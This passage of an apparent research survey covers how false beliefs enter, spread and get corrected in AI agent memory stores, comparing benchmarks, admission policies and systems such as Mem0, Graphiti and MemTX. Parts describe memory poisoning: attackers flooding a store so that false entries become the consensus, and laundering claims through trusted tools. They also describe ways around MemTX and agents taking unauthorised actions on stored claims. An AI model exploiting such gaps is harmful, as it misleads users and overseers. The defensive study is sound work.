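*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* follows what agents do with false claims once they are in memory, which neither of those studies did. It uses the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, published in September 2026, in which a team of six agents shares one store for six rounds. In each round, some agents receive documents, and all six can read the store and propose claims for it. Agents must list each claim's sources and any stored belief it relies on. An admission policy then decides whether to save the claim.

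At the end, a separate model answers a question using only the store. In round 2 of one invented scenario, two agents receive web pages that name different heads of the Croften county board, Petra Kyle and Maro Dain. In round 4, a third agent receives a local register that confirms Petra Kyle. The question tests which name a reader of the store would give.

The researchers ran 100 such setups with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. When the store held one false belief about the question and no true one, the answering model repeated the false belief 97–99% of the time. The prompt told the model to use only the shared beliefs, which makes the high rate less alarming. Still, the result shows that nothing at the reading stage will catch such a mistake if the answering model has no other source.

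A true belief beside the false one greatly reduced the share of answers that gave only the false value, to the 15% mentioned earlier. Another 46 of the 160 answers gave both values. Qwen mentioned the false value in 60% of its answers and Claude in 16%.

This protection seemed to weaken as false beliefs accumulated. But the 42% mentioned earlier for three or more false beliefs comes from only 24 answers, and none of the eight answers with exactly two gave the false value alone. Also, every store with both true and false beliefs came from scenarios like the county board one, in which an official source later confirmed the truth.

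### Why counting independent sources also rejects the truth

The benchmark compares eight admission policies, including one that saves nothing. The main ones are:

- **Share all** saves every claim.
- **Majority vote** saves a claim if a cited source supports it and nothing visible contradicts it.
- **Independence vote** requires two supporting sources, and counts near-identical texts as one.
- **Source-type rule** requires up-to-date support from an official source and no contradiction.
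- **Model judge** asks a language model to decide.

The two remaining policies are Dong and colleagues' copy detection and the rule of sending related observations for review. Both made the same decisions as the independence vote with three of the four models, and similar ones with Claude. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the four models. The last column covers only scenarios that contained a true answer.

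| Policy | False claims saved | True claims saved | False answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share all | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | 11–100% | 10–96% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Model judge | 33–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Independence vote | 12–31% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 17% |
| Source-type rule | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |

The independence vote led to fewer false answers than sharing everything, but it also kept out most of the true claims. A true claim often has only one source, and the rule can't save it until a second source appears. In the 60 basic scenarios for each model, the independence vote saved nothing. It would also reject Dana's correction, since Dana is the only person who reported Room 310.

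The rule saved a larger share of false claims than of true ones partly because of the mix of scenarios. Twenty scenarios paired a false claim with a reworded copy, which the rule often wrongly counted as a second source, and only ten paired a true claim with independent support.

Rejecting most copies of a false claim may not be enough. With Llama, majority vote rejected 89% of false claims, but false answers fell only from 47% to 45%. Most of the false claims repeated one another, and a single saved copy was enough to mislead the answering model.

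Better rules may be possible. The benchmark also has 400 fixed test cases, built partly from fact-checking datasets, each with a reference decision. Two simple classifiers trained on similar cases matched the reference decision about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for the best hand-written rule. The classifiers needed all the evidence for a case at once, so the researchers could not test them on the running teams.

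### When the source label is wrong

The source-type rule gave the best balance, but it depends on a label that can be wrong. To test this, the researchers gave one agent a false claim and a copy of it in the same round. They then reworded the copy, and finally labelled it as an official register instead of a web page. The table shows how often the answering model gave the false value.

| Policy | Identical copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy labelled official |
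|---|---|---|---|
| Share all | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| Independence vote | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| Source-type rule | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Grouping by meaning | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| Perfect lineage | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Rewording defeated the independence vote, and a false label defeated the source-type rule. Grouping by meaning caught most of the rewordings by treating two texts as copies if each implies the other. Perfect lineage gives the independence vote the true record of which source copied which, a record no real system would have. The researchers tested these last two policies only with Qwen and Claude.

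Even a perfect record of where a claim came from can't show whether it is true. The researchers also repeated the comparison with true claims and with false claims that had independent support. The table shows how often each policy saved the claim.

| Policy | False, reworded copy | True, reworded copy | False, independent support | True, independent support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence vote | 72% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
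| Source-type rule | 0% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Grouping by meaning | 10% | 15% | 95% | 95% |
| Perfect lineage | 0% | 0% | 95% | 90% |

With perfect lineage, the policy rejected true copied claims as readily as false ones, and it saved almost every claim with two independent sources, whether true or false. Lineage therefore corrects the count of reports, but the system still needs another way to judge whether they are right. The tests were small, with ten setups per model in each column.

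### Mem0, A-MemGuard and the effect of rereading

The researchers also tested parts of two published systems in the benchmark. With Mem0 as the store and no other filter, 50–62% of setups ended with a false belief in memory, compared with 50–63% for the benchmark's own store. Mem0 merged 86% of the claims saved by Llama's agents into existing entries, but it mostly merged false claims with false beliefs already in the store. When the source-type rule filtered claims first, false answers fell to 6–9%, the same range as with that rule alone.

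*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence with a consistency check, which compares an entry with related memories to find reasoning that differs from the consensus, and a separate store of lessons from past mistakes. The benchmark used only the consistency check and gave it each claim with its cited sources and the five most similar beliefs.

The check rejected 18% of false claims from Llama's agents and at most 1% from the others. With Claude, it withheld about half of all claims but none of the false ones, because each false claim arrived with a document that supported it. That makes this a hard test for a method designed to find entries that stand out. A consensus check is also weak when copies pile up. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, reports that A-MemGuard fails when an attacker adds so many consistent false entries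 that they become the consensus.

A final test measured how much the agents' rereading of the store contributed to the errors. In 60 setups with a policy of sharing everything, the researchers switched off the agents' access to the store but still let the answering model read it.

| Measure | Qwen, rereading on | Qwen, rereading off | Claude, rereading on | Claude, rereading off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
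| Claims per setup | 1.3 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 2.2 |
| False beliefs saved in total | 33 | 33 | 28 | 27 |
| False answers | 30% | 25% | 27% | 23% |

About three-quarters of the claims from Claude's agents disappeared, but the number of false beliefs hardly changed. Most of the false beliefs came from the documents, and rereading mainly added agreement with existing claims. That agreement could do more harm under a policy that saves a claim once enough entries support it. This test did not cover such a policy, and six rounds may also be too few for the loops described earlier to develop.

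None of the policies withdrew a belief. The store allowed agents' beliefs to be contested, demoted or replaced, but all 1,695 false beliefs the policies admitted stayed uncorrected. The benchmark is therefore good evidence about keeping false beliefs out, but weaker evidence about correcting them.

### How summaries turn a rumour into a fact

An agent can also lose a source label when it saves a claim, even if it read the source correctly. Suppose a colleague writes, "I heard the budget meeting is in Room 204," and the agent saves "The budget meeting is in Room 204." The saved entry no longer shows that the claim was a rumour.

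*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this with the AuthMem-Bench benchmark, which has 350 pairs of conversations. In each pair, the same claim comes from the user in one conversation and from a source without the authority to settle it in the other. For example, the user might say they live in Seattle, or a third party might say it about them. Other pairs test whether an assistant's suggestion becomes the user's decision, or whether an outside procedure becomes a standing rule.

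One study tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from existing products, with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the summaries gave some claims more authority than their source allowed. In the remaining combination, the model saved none of the claims from unauthorised sources.

On average, the models left out 74.0% of these claims, saved 8.2% with the right limits and saved 17.8% as if they had more authority than they did. About two-thirds of the claims they kept lost an important limit. When the instructions required the models to keep the claim, the share saved with too much authority rose to 55.8%. Telling the models to preserve who made the claim, how certain it was and whether the user had endorsed it reduced that share to 9.9%, and they kept about as many claims.

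Zhan and colleagues then tested whether the missing source changed what an agent did. They gave seven models a stored claim and a task that depended on it, such as updating a customer's account. The agent should act on the claim only if the user had authorised it.

| What the agent received | Unauthorised actions | Authorised tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
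| The claim with a separate authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Both the source and the label | 2.7% | 53.9% |
| The claim with the strictest label from the whole conversation | 5.1% | 5.1% |

Mentioning the source in the text helped much less than adding a separate label. Hu and Ramachandran similarly found that an official-sounding source had only a modest effect on which entry a model followed. The labels here may have worked better because they indicate what an agent may do with a claim, not just where it came from.

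An agent can produce these labels automatically. In a test that ran from conversation to action, one model identified the main message behind each saved claim, and a fixed rule turned the sender's role into a label. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to none in 350 cases, and the task completion rate stayed at about 40%. One reason so many authorised tasks still failed is that the labels could not restore claims the summaries had left out.

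AuthMem-Bench tests permission, so an agent can pass by following a user who is mistaken. For Dana's assistant, the labels would help most by separating what Dana said from what the assistant had concluded.

### Limiting what an untrusted source can change

A system can also use the source to limit how far each report changes its beliefs. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tests a store called Nous that keeps a probability for each possible value of a fact. Every report has a reliability r, which is the lower of two scores. One comes from the source and the other from how confidently the report is worded:

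r = min(source, wording)

Confident wording can't raise a report above the limit set by its source. This limit matters because a confident tone is easy to fake. When Singh wrote false claims in an authoritative style, the system's wording score averaged 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged claims.

If a fact has two possible values, each report with reliability r multiplies the odds of the value it supports by r / (1 − r). At r = 0.5 this factor is 1, so no number of reports changes the odds. At r = 0.2 it is 0.25, so each report lowers the odds of the value it supports. At r = 0.55 it is about 1.22, so each additional copy raises the odds. Fifty such reports multiply the odds by about 23,000, which outweighs four opposing reports with a reliability of 0.9, whose combined factor is 9⁴, or 6,561.

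Singh's simulations agree with this calculation. Fifty false reports from a source rated 0.2 never overturned a belief based on four trusted reports. A majority vote failed with ten false reports, and a rule that keeps the newest value failed with one. The protection held for sources rated up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55. The formula treats every report as new evidence, so it protects against copies only when their source has a low rating.

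The limit also blocks true corrections from low-rated sources. When Singh sent correct information through a source rated 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. Dana's own message would probably get a high rating, but a colleague's email giving the right room might not.

A false claim can also gain a better rating by passing through a trusted tool. If the tool reads an untrusted web page and the store rates the tool instead of the page, the attack succeeds every time. It fails again if the claim keeps the page's low rating through each step. *MemLineage* (2026) explains that the text alone can't show which rating a claim deserves, because a summary of planted content can look exactly like an honest summary. Its design therefore attaches a signed trust label to each entry, along with a list of the entries it came from.

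Singh assigned the source ratings by hand and did not build the tracking through tools, so these results show how the rule behaves when the ratings are right. The benefit also depends on some reports being unreliable. On ordinary conversations from a standard memory test, keeping the newest value instead of updating probabilities did not lower accuracy.

### Undoing what the agent built on a mistake

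When Dana corrects the meeting room, the agenda that the assistant already sent out is also wrong. A record of where each entry came from lets a system find what else was based on the old entry. Li and colleagues built MemTX to do this, using a method from databases in which a program first proposes a change and commits it later.

MemTX makes four checks before it commits a new entry. It first checks that the writer is confident enough or the source trusted enough, and then that the fact applies at the current time. Next, it looks for a conflicting entry about the same attribute. If another agent changed that entry after the writer began, MemTX rejects the new one. Otherwise it keeps the entry from the source with more authority, and refers ties between different sources to the user. Finally, it checks that none of the new entry's ancestors are awaiting withdrawal.

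If the agent later withdraws an entry, MemTX follows the lineage forward. It withdraws beliefs derived from the entry, sets summaries aside to be rebuilt, and records which actions the agent should reverse and which it can no longer undo. If the assistant withdrew Monday's entry, MemTX would flag both the coffee order and the agenda, but it would not cancel the order.

Li and colleagues compared MemTX with eight alternatives on 90 cases. Sixty contained a trap, and the other 30 were ordinary tasks that a cautious system might wrongly block. With four of the five models, MemTX handled 81–96% of cases correctly, 11 to 13 points more than the best alternative. With GPT-5.5 it had no advantage, handling 75.6% correctly compared with 77.8% for the best alternative.

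A second test used the saved beliefs in 24 refund decisions, and MemTX led to no wrong irreversible actions with any model. The alternative that had matched it on GPT-5.5 led to wrong irreversible actions in 25% of the decisions. Removing the rollback from MemTX lowered its score on the main test by about 11 points, so tracking what depends on a mistake seems useful. But the researchers designed the cases around the failures that MemTX addresses, and wrote most of the competing versions themselves.

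The tests also revealed two ways around the protection. A rejected late entry could get through if the agent tried again, because the second attempt started after the newer entry and no longer counted as late. The protection also failed when lineage was missing. In one group of cases, agents copied private information into a shared summary without naming the original entry as its parent, and every system failed all of these cases with every model.

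Rolling back an entry doesn't correct copies that have no recorded parent. Agents in the Correlated Promotion Benchmark had to name the beliefs behind their claims, but most of the false claims from the Llama agents were restatements that cited nothing.

The program could instead log every entry that an agent read before writing a new one. The log would not depend on the agent's own account, but it would not show which entries the agent had used. Treating every entry the agent read as a source of the new one could be far too cautious. When Zhan and colleagues gave each claim the strictest label from its whole conversation, agents took few unauthorised actions but completed only 5.1% of the authorised tasks.

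## How well do systems that edit or overwrite old entries work?

If a correction replaces the wrong entry as soon as it arrives, no later search can return the mistake, and no model has to choose between the two. The system must first match the correction to the stored fact and then deal with the old entry, which memory products do in different ways.

### Four ways to change an old entry

Suppose the store holds "The budget meeting is in Room 204", and Dana writes, "The budget meeting is in Room 310, not Room 204."

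Mem0's original design calls a language model twice, first to extract facts and then to choose whether to add each fact, update a similar entry, delete one or change nothing. Here it should choose UPDATE, which leaves a single entry with Room 310.

Graphiti, the open-source engine behind the memory product Zep, keeps a knowledge graph. A model turns the message into an edge from the budget meeting to Room 310. If this contradicts an older edge, Graphiti invalidates the older one by marking it as no longer valid from a certain date, but keeps it in the store. An end date suits Dana's correction less well than it would suit a meeting that really moved on Thursday, because it implies that the meeting was in Room 204 until that date.

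LangMem, LangChain's memory library, works much like Mem0 but makes the decision in one call. A model reads the message alongside similar stored entries and returns entries to insert and changes to existing ones. By default, it can't delete anything.

ERASE, a research method from 2025, edits the old entries before it adds the new one. It finds the five stored entries nearest to the message, and a model decides whether to keep, rewrite or delete each one. One correction could fix all three of the assistant's entries for Room 204 if the search finds them.

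### How the four performed on 150 facts

Murshed tested these mechanisms on 150 of StaleBench's facts, given to the systems as 329 sentences in date order. ERASE had no released version, so Murshed rebuilt it from the paper. Qwen2.5-14B made the memory decisions for Mem0 and Graphiti in the table, while LangMem and ERASE were run with both Qwen2.5-14B and the larger GLM-4.6. Qwen2.5-14B then answered the questions from the top five results, without dates. The last column shows results from repeating the test with short forms of names in the later sentences.

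| System | Current version first | Both versions in the top five | Correct answers | Correct answers, short forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine search | 46.0% | 97.3% | 57.3% | 42.7% |
| Mem0, older release (0.1.118) | 57.3% | 59.3% | 72.0% | 50.0% |
| Mem0, later release (2.0.11) | 48.0% | 94.7% | 62.7% | 58.0% |
| Graphiti, default search | 34.7% | 94.7% | 59.3% | 43.3% |
| Graphiti, valid facts first | 83.3% | 12.0% | 89.3% | 77.3% |
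| LangMem with Qwen2.5-14B | 77.3% | 17.3% | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| LangMem with GLM-4.6 | 14.7% | 75.3% | 61.3% | 41.3% |
| ERASE with Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 10.0% | 86.7% | 80.7% |
| ERASE with GLM-4.6 | 95.3% | 6.0% | 98.0% | 81.3% |
| Name matching on entries and questions | 100% | 0.7% | 100% | 92.0% |

The last row shows the fuzzy name matcher described earlier. It uses no language model and still did best, but it had a list of the subjects' names, which the other systems lacked.

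In the older Mem0 release, the model made 149 updates and 31 deletions. But an update often changed only the record of which sentence an entry came from and left the old text in place. For 84 of the 150 questions, the results included an entry that Mem0 had marked as updated but still gave the old value. The current version came first 91.3% of the time when judged by the source records, but only 57.3% of the time when judged by the text.

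A stronger model, GLM-4.6, fixed that problem but exposed another. Mem0's standard instructions are to extract facts about the user, and none of the test sentences were about the user. GLM-4.6 followed them literally and extracted nothing from 307 of the 329 sentences. After Murshed changed the instructions, GLM-4.6 rewrote the old text properly, and the current version came first 79.3% of the time by either measure.

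The later Mem0 release has no step for deciding whether to update old entries when new information arrives. It turned the 329 sentences into 857 entries and changed none of them afterwards. Even so, correct answers fell only from 72.0% to 62.7%, and the later release did better than the older one with short forms.

To find out how much Mem0's update step contributed, Murshed grouped the retrieved entries by subject and kept only the oldest in each group. If Mem0 had replaced the old value, the oldest remaining entry would also be the current one. The reader answered 35.3% of questions correctly with the older release and 0.7% with the later one, the same as with a store that keeps everything. The update step in the older release therefore seems to have fully replaced the old value for only about a third of the facts.

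Graphiti had the opposite problem. It marked 157 edges as invalid, close to the 179 changes in the data, but its default search didn't use those marks. On 96 of the 150 questions, it ranked an invalid edge above a valid one. When Murshed moved the valid edges to the front, the share of questions for which the current version ranked first rose from 34.7% to 83.3%. Using GLM-4.6 for the memory decisions barely changed either figure. Developers who rely on Graphiti's corrections should turn on its optional validity filter.

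LangMem did worse with the larger model, GLM-4.6, which combined each subject's history into one long entry, such as a racer's career with Honda from 2000 to 2003, Yamaha from 2004 to 2010, and so on. In 72.0% of cases, the first result gave both the current value and an old one. About a quarter of these entries named a year after 2020, when the data ends, so the model had added facts from its training. These facts may be true, but the store no longer separates them from the information the agent received.

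ERASE with GLM-4.6 had the best results of the four mechanisms. With Qwen2.5-14B, ERASE deleted facts about people whom the new sentence didn't mention, and the search results no longer contained any version of 13.3% of the facts, compared with 1.3% with GLM-4.6. Both models had trouble with shortened names, because a search based on a sentence about "Ebrard" may not find the entry for "Marcelo Ebrard" that the sentence should replace.

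The test is small, and its sentences are much tidier than real conversation. Like StaleBench's other results, its results are better evidence of how systems handle updates than of how they handle corrections like Dana's.

### Why Mem0 stopped updating entries

Mem0 removed the update step in its new algorithm, which it dates to April 2026. Its migration guide for self-hosted users, *Open Source*, describes the new extraction as a single call that only adds entries, and the hosted version works the same way. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the store keeps both cities.

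Mem0 says it made the change because the second model call was slow and lost information. Overwriting sometimes erased important details, and deleting sometimes removed facts that would have been useful later. The concern about lost information is reasonable, given how often ERASE deleted the wrong facts with the smaller model.

Mem0 reports that its score on LongMemEval, a test of memory over long conversations, rose from 67.8 to 94.4. The score comes from the hosted version, whose search can return up to 200 entries. At that size, 19 copies of a mistake can't push a correction out of the results, but the reader may receive all 19 along with it. The score also covers several kinds of question, so it doesn't show how well Mem0 handles facts that have changed.

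### Overwriting compared with invalidation

Murshed also compared overwriting with invalidation, using the same method to detect matching facts for both. With accurate name matching, both put the current version first 97.2% of the time. Invalidation kept 995 entries instead of 467, but wrongly retired facts could be restored. With a similarity threshold, which often matched the wrong facts, invalidation did slightly worse than overwriting (82.1% against 85.9%).

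Both can fail when information arrives late. Suppose Dana corrects the room on Thursday, and on Friday the assistant reads a Tuesday email that still lists Room 204. If the system replaces the stored entry with whatever it read last, it restores the wrong room.

In a simulation, Murshed delivered the last two versions of some facts in reverse order. When half of the facts were affected, overwriting's score fell from 97.2% to 48.6%. The search results still contained only one version of each fact, so the reader had no sign that anything was wrong.

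When Murshed shuffled the order of arrival, a rule that replaces an entry only if the new one has a later date stayed at 97.2%. When Murshed shuffled the dates instead, this rule fell to 48.8% and ordinary overwriting was unaffected. Which rule is better depends on whether an agent's dates or its order of arrival is more reliable.

Overwriting also makes it hard to undo a bad correction. If Dana writes, "Ignore my last message," a store that has overwritten Room 204 can't restore it. *MoM* (2026) proposes a store that shows the agent one current value for each fact, but links that value to the one it replaced and records where each came from. If someone retracts the new value, the system can follow the link and restore the old one.

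*DISCERN* (2026) also keeps old values and chooses between them only when someone asks a question. If a fact has changed, it gives the latest value and mentions the previous one. It declines to answer if the store has no active value, and it asks the user if more than one reading remains possible. This would suit both "Where is the meeting?" and "Where did we meet last month?"

### Choosing the version by rule

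When a store keeps several versions, a program can choose between them with a fixed rule instead of leaving the choice to the reader. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, tested this on FactConsolidation, the task in which statements with higher numbers are newer. Their method has three steps:

1. A BM25 search returns ten statements.
2. A model lists every statement that answers the question, with its number and value, but doesn't choose between them.
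3. A line of code returns the value with the highest number.

For Dana's store, the second step would list Room 204 three times, from Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and Room 310 once, from Thursday. The code would then return Room 310, because the rule depends only on the dates, not on the number of copies. The extra copies of the mistake could still keep the correction out of the ten search results earlier in the process.

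Reddy and Challaram used GPT-4o-mini to compare this method with two others. In one, the model answered directly from the ten statements. In the other, it made the list and then chose the newest value itself. The table shows the share of correct answers for the longest collection of statements and the average over four lengths, each tested with 100 questions.

| Method | Longest collection (262,000 tokens) | Average |
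|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 61% | 67.2% |
| Model makes a list, then chooses | 82% | 76.0% |
| Model makes a list, code chooses | 82% | 78.0% |

Most of the improvement came from making the list. Once the model had the competing values, it usually picked the newest without help from code. In the 205 cases where the list had at least two statements, the code was right 95.6% of the time and the model 89.8%. The direct method also ran with a setting that makes answers more random, which may partly explain why it did worse.

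The method did not clearly help with conversations. On 45 LongMemEval questions about facts that had changed, it answered 26 correctly, compared with 29 for the direct method. The difference could easily be chance, but the result gives no reason to expect a large gain in ordinary use. People often mention a change in passing, while FactConsolidation has short statements with clear numbers.

The newest-value rule fails if the assistant repeats the mistake after the correction, as does every method that trusts the newest entry. The same design could use another rule, such as preferring Dana's messages to the assistant's notes, but Reddy and Challaram tested only the newest-value rule.

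*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) proposes a similar step that fits into a single prompt. Before answering, the model briefly lists, in order, every message that set or changed the relevant facts. It then recalculates anything that depended on an old value. This adds no model calls and works with any store that can supply the numbered messages. The model treats a fact as current until it expires or a message explicitly replaces it. This rule keeps vague hints from overwriting facts, but it would probably miss changes that a user only implies.

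### Finding the other entries that a change affects

CUPMEM, the prototype that Chao and colleagues built alongside the STALE benchmark, is designed for implied changes. It files each entry under an area of the user's life, such as health or travel, and a more specific slot within that area. When a new conversation arrives, it works as follows:

1. A model extracts anything that may have changed, such as a broken leg.
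2. The system collects old entries that the change might affect. It looks in the same slot, in slots that depend on it, and among a limited number of other entries from the whole store. A broken leg would lead it to check how the user gets to work.
3. A model labels each of these entries as still true, outdated, replaced or unknown.

The system supports its answers only with entries that are still true and treats outdated entries as history. If a question assumes an outdated fact, the system rejects the assumption.

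The "unknown" label would also handle the earlier example in which Dana takes back what she said about the room without giving a new one. Deleting the entry would remove the wrong room, but it would leave no record that the room is in doubt.

With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMEM scored 68.0% overall, compared with 8.3% for Mem0 and 6.0% for Zep. Its largest gains were on questions with a false premise. It answered 78.0% of these correctly when the change was to the same attribute and 75.0% when it was to a linked one, far more than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. On ordinary requests, CUPMEM scored only 32.0% and 43.0%, well below Gemini. A correct store evidently wasn't enough for GPT-4o-mini to plan around the change, but a stronger model might do better with it.

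The results for LightMem suggest that the labelling step matters because the model can fail to recognise that an entry is outdated even when the search finds it. When new evidence arrived, LightMem's search found the outdated entry in 60.5% of cases, but the model marked only 3.3% of those entries for an update.

There are two reasons to be cautious about CUPMEM's score. First, its developers also wrote the benchmark, and its step for rejecting assumptions closely matches the benchmark's false-premise questions, although they did fix the list of life areas before testing. Second, every scenario contains a real change, so a system that retired too many old entries could still score well, and the benchmark doesn't measure how many true facts it lost.

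### Keeping a probability for each version

Liao and colleagues avoid retiring entries outright. Their system, BeliefMem, stores each possible value of a fact with a score between 0 and 1. When a new message supports a value, the score p becomes

p' = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − s)

where s is a language model's estimate of how strongly the message supports that value. The score can't go above 0.99. If a message supports a different value of the same fact, the score drops to 0.25.

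The table applies this to Dana's store. It assumes a support of 0.7 for each of the assistant's notes and 0.9 for Dana's correction.

| Event | Score for Room 204 | Score for Room 310 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: the assistant misreads the invitation | 0.7 | None |
| Tuesday: it logs the agenda | 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91 | None |
| Wednesday: it logs the coffee order | 1 − 0.09 × 0.3 = 0.973 | None |
| Thursday: Dana corrects the room | 0.25 | 0.9 |
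| Friday: the assistant repeats Room 204 in a reply | 1 − 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.775 | 0.25 |

By Wednesday, the score for Room 204 is far too high because the formula counts three notes based on one misread invitation as three separate pieces of evidence. Dana's message still lowers the score to 0.25, however many notes the assistant has made.

Friday's reply undoes the correction just as easily. When two values conflict, the one with the latest support scores higher because the other has just dropped to 0.25. BeliefMem therefore works much like keeping the newest value, except that the agent can still see the alternative. Dana's message has no lasting advantage over the assistant's own log because the formula has no separate term for the source.

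Liao and colleagues tested corrections on 102 wrong entries from an agent's memory of tasks in a simulated household. Each wrong entry ranked high in search results that lacked the right conclusion. They made ten updates per entry, choosing at random between observations that hinted at the right conclusion and observations that supported wrong ones.

BeliefMem ranked the right conclusion above the wrong one nearly twice as often as a memory that stored a single conclusion, and it needed 4.75 updates on average to do so. This is encouraging, especially since some of the observations were misleading, but the test measured only how entries were ranked, not whether the agent then acted correctly. Almost five updates would also be slow for a user who expects to make a correction once.

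Other tests show that keeping the alternatives helps the agent's work. The agent completed 59.9% of household tasks with the full system, 51.8% when the system kept every conclusion but hid the scores, and 28.7% when it kept only the likeliest conclusion for each fact. Most of the benefit on these tasks therefore came from seeing the alternatives. Hiding the scores did much more harm on questions about long conversations, where it lowered the average answer score from 42.4 to 28.5.

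### Do systems that accept corrections also accept false ones?

A system that replaced an entry whenever someone contradicted it would handle every correction Dana made, but it would also accept every rumour. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026) uses a benchmark called MemProbe to test six memory systems for both missing corrections and accepting rumours.

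MemProbe has 56 short histories and 224 questions. In some histories, a reliable source changes a fact and the system should accept the change. Ding and Wu call accuracy on these plasticity. In others, the new claim is weak, such as a rumour or an assistant's invention, and the system should keep the old value. They call accuracy on these stability. They also measured how well each system kept a record of where a claim came from and whether it had been accepted. Gemini 3 Flash answered the questions for every system.

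| System | Plasticity | Stability | Questions about sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 28.6% | 54.5% | 17.7% |
| MemoryOS | 54.5% | 66.1% | 33.9% |
| Graphiti | 58.9% | 66.1% | 41.9% |
| LangMem | 63.4% | 67.0% | 46.8% |
| Cognee | 75.0% | 88.4% | 64.5% |
| A-MEM | 91.1% | 85.7% | 64.5% |

Systems that were better at accepting valid changes were mostly better at resisting weak ones too. The one exception is that A-MEM accepted far more valid changes than Cognee but was slightly worse at resisting weak ones.

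Tuning Mem0 to accept more corrections might still make it accept more false ones. The scores can't rule out such a trade-off within a single system, because both groups include questions about the previous value, the source and the order of events, and a system that loses these details scores badly on both.

Losing the source is a likely reason some systems did badly on both, because without it a reader can't tell Dana's correction from an overheard remark. Ding and Wu checked each wrong answer about a source by hand. In 6 to 9 cases per system, the retrieved memory contained the source but the reader missed it. The number of cases where the retrieved memory lacked the source varied much more, from 1 for Cognee and 2 for A-MEM to 20 for Mem0.

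Graphiti and LangMem had almost the same overall accuracy (62.5% and 65.2%) but made different mistakes. Graphiti gave the previous value correctly 96.4% of the time and the current value 66.1% of the time. For LangMem, the figures were 67.9% and 80.4%. This fits their designs, since Graphiti keeps old facts and LangMem overwrites them.

A-MEM's strong results don't carry over to every setting. It scored only 5.1% on STALE, where the changes are implied and a weaker model answers the questions. Planted entries also often misled it in the MemoryDojo tests described earlier. A weak claim in a short history is apparently much easier to resist than one that an attacker has written to look useful.

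### Rewriting the whole store on a schedule

The methods so far act when a message arrives or when someone asks a question, but a system can also clean up its store in the background. *Dreams*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, describes a research preview of such a feature for agents built on Claude. A "dream" is a separate job that reads an agent's store and transcripts of past sessions, then writes a new store with duplicates merged, outdated or contradicted entries replaced with the latest value, and new insights added.

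The job never changes the original store, so a developer can inspect the new version and discard it if something went wrong. This protects against the losses that led Mem0 to give up overwriting, but only if someone checks the result. Reading the transcripts should also help, because the model can compare an entry with what the user said.

According to *Supersede* (2026), OpenAI's "Dreaming", Anthropic's Claude memory and Google's Gemini personalization all use background processes that rewrite a user's memory to keep it current. *Supersede* trains an agent that rewrites its notes after every session, and rewards it for keeping the current value of a fact that has changed.

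A scheduled rewrite can replace an old value only if the model can tell which value is current. In *The Memory Problem Isn't Retrieval*, an essay about running a personal agent, melodykoh points out that a fact can go out of date without anything in the record contradicting it. A rewrite would leave such a fact in place. The essay also describes a rule that melodykoh had replaced but that stayed in the agent's notes file, and the agent kept following it for weeks. A rewrite might have removed that rule, because its replacement was on record.

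Repeated rewriting can also make notes worse. In the puzzle tests described earlier, a model that kept revising its notes ended up with notes that were worse than the solutions it started from. A limit on length may add to the problem. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) cites a study by Patel in which an agent kept its own notes within a size limit instead of reading the whole conversation. The agent became less accurate on questions about changed facts, and the loss grew with the length of the conversation, even when the limit grew in proportion.

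Those notes were free text. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* predicts that a store with one labelled place for each fact, and an explicit record of what replaced what, would stay accurate as long as it had room for all the facts. Dreams differs from both designs because it can go back to the transcripts, so neither result shows how much a store would lose after many dreams. A fair test would give an agent a known set of corrections, run Dreams repeatedly, and count how many corrections and how many true older facts remained.

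## How can a wrong entry be removed for good?

Deleting or overwriting a wrong entry fixes only the text the system finds. The same mistake may be in other notes, in a summary, or in a rule the agent drew from them, and any of these can bring it back.

### What one deletion leaves behind

Suppose Dana's assistant has Monday's entry, "The budget meeting is in Room 204," and two paraphrases, "Finance goes over the budget in 204" and "Dana's money meeting: second floor, room 204." It has also written a weekly summary, "Dana ran the budget meeting in Room 204 and moved the hiring meeting to Wednesday," and a rule, "Send the budget meeting's coffee to Room 204." Dana corrects the room, and the system deletes Monday's entry. The next search can still return the other four. To remove the belief, the system has to deal with all of these:

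| What still has Room 204 | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| The two paraphrases | Find them by meaning or by recorded source, and delete them |
| The weekly summary | Take out the room and keep the part about the hiring meeting |
| The coffee rule | Change the room to 310 |
| Saved answers, and notes already loaded into a session | Clear them and load the notes again |
| The chat log and the invitation | Keep them, but don't extract the old room from them again |
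| Backups | Repeat the deletion after restoring one |

The system can easily miss one of the four remaining entries. If it has an independent 90% chance of finding each one, it finds all four only 66% of the time.

Some entries also can't simply be deleted. *The Agent That Remembers What You Took Back*, a post on the software blog tianpan.co, gives an invented example in which a user says they were never vegetarian. The store has "vegetarian", "doesn't eat meat" and "ordered the veggie option twice", spread over two sections. Replacing the closest match would leave the other two. The user really did place those orders, so the agent should keep the record of them but stop concluding from it that the user is vegetarian.

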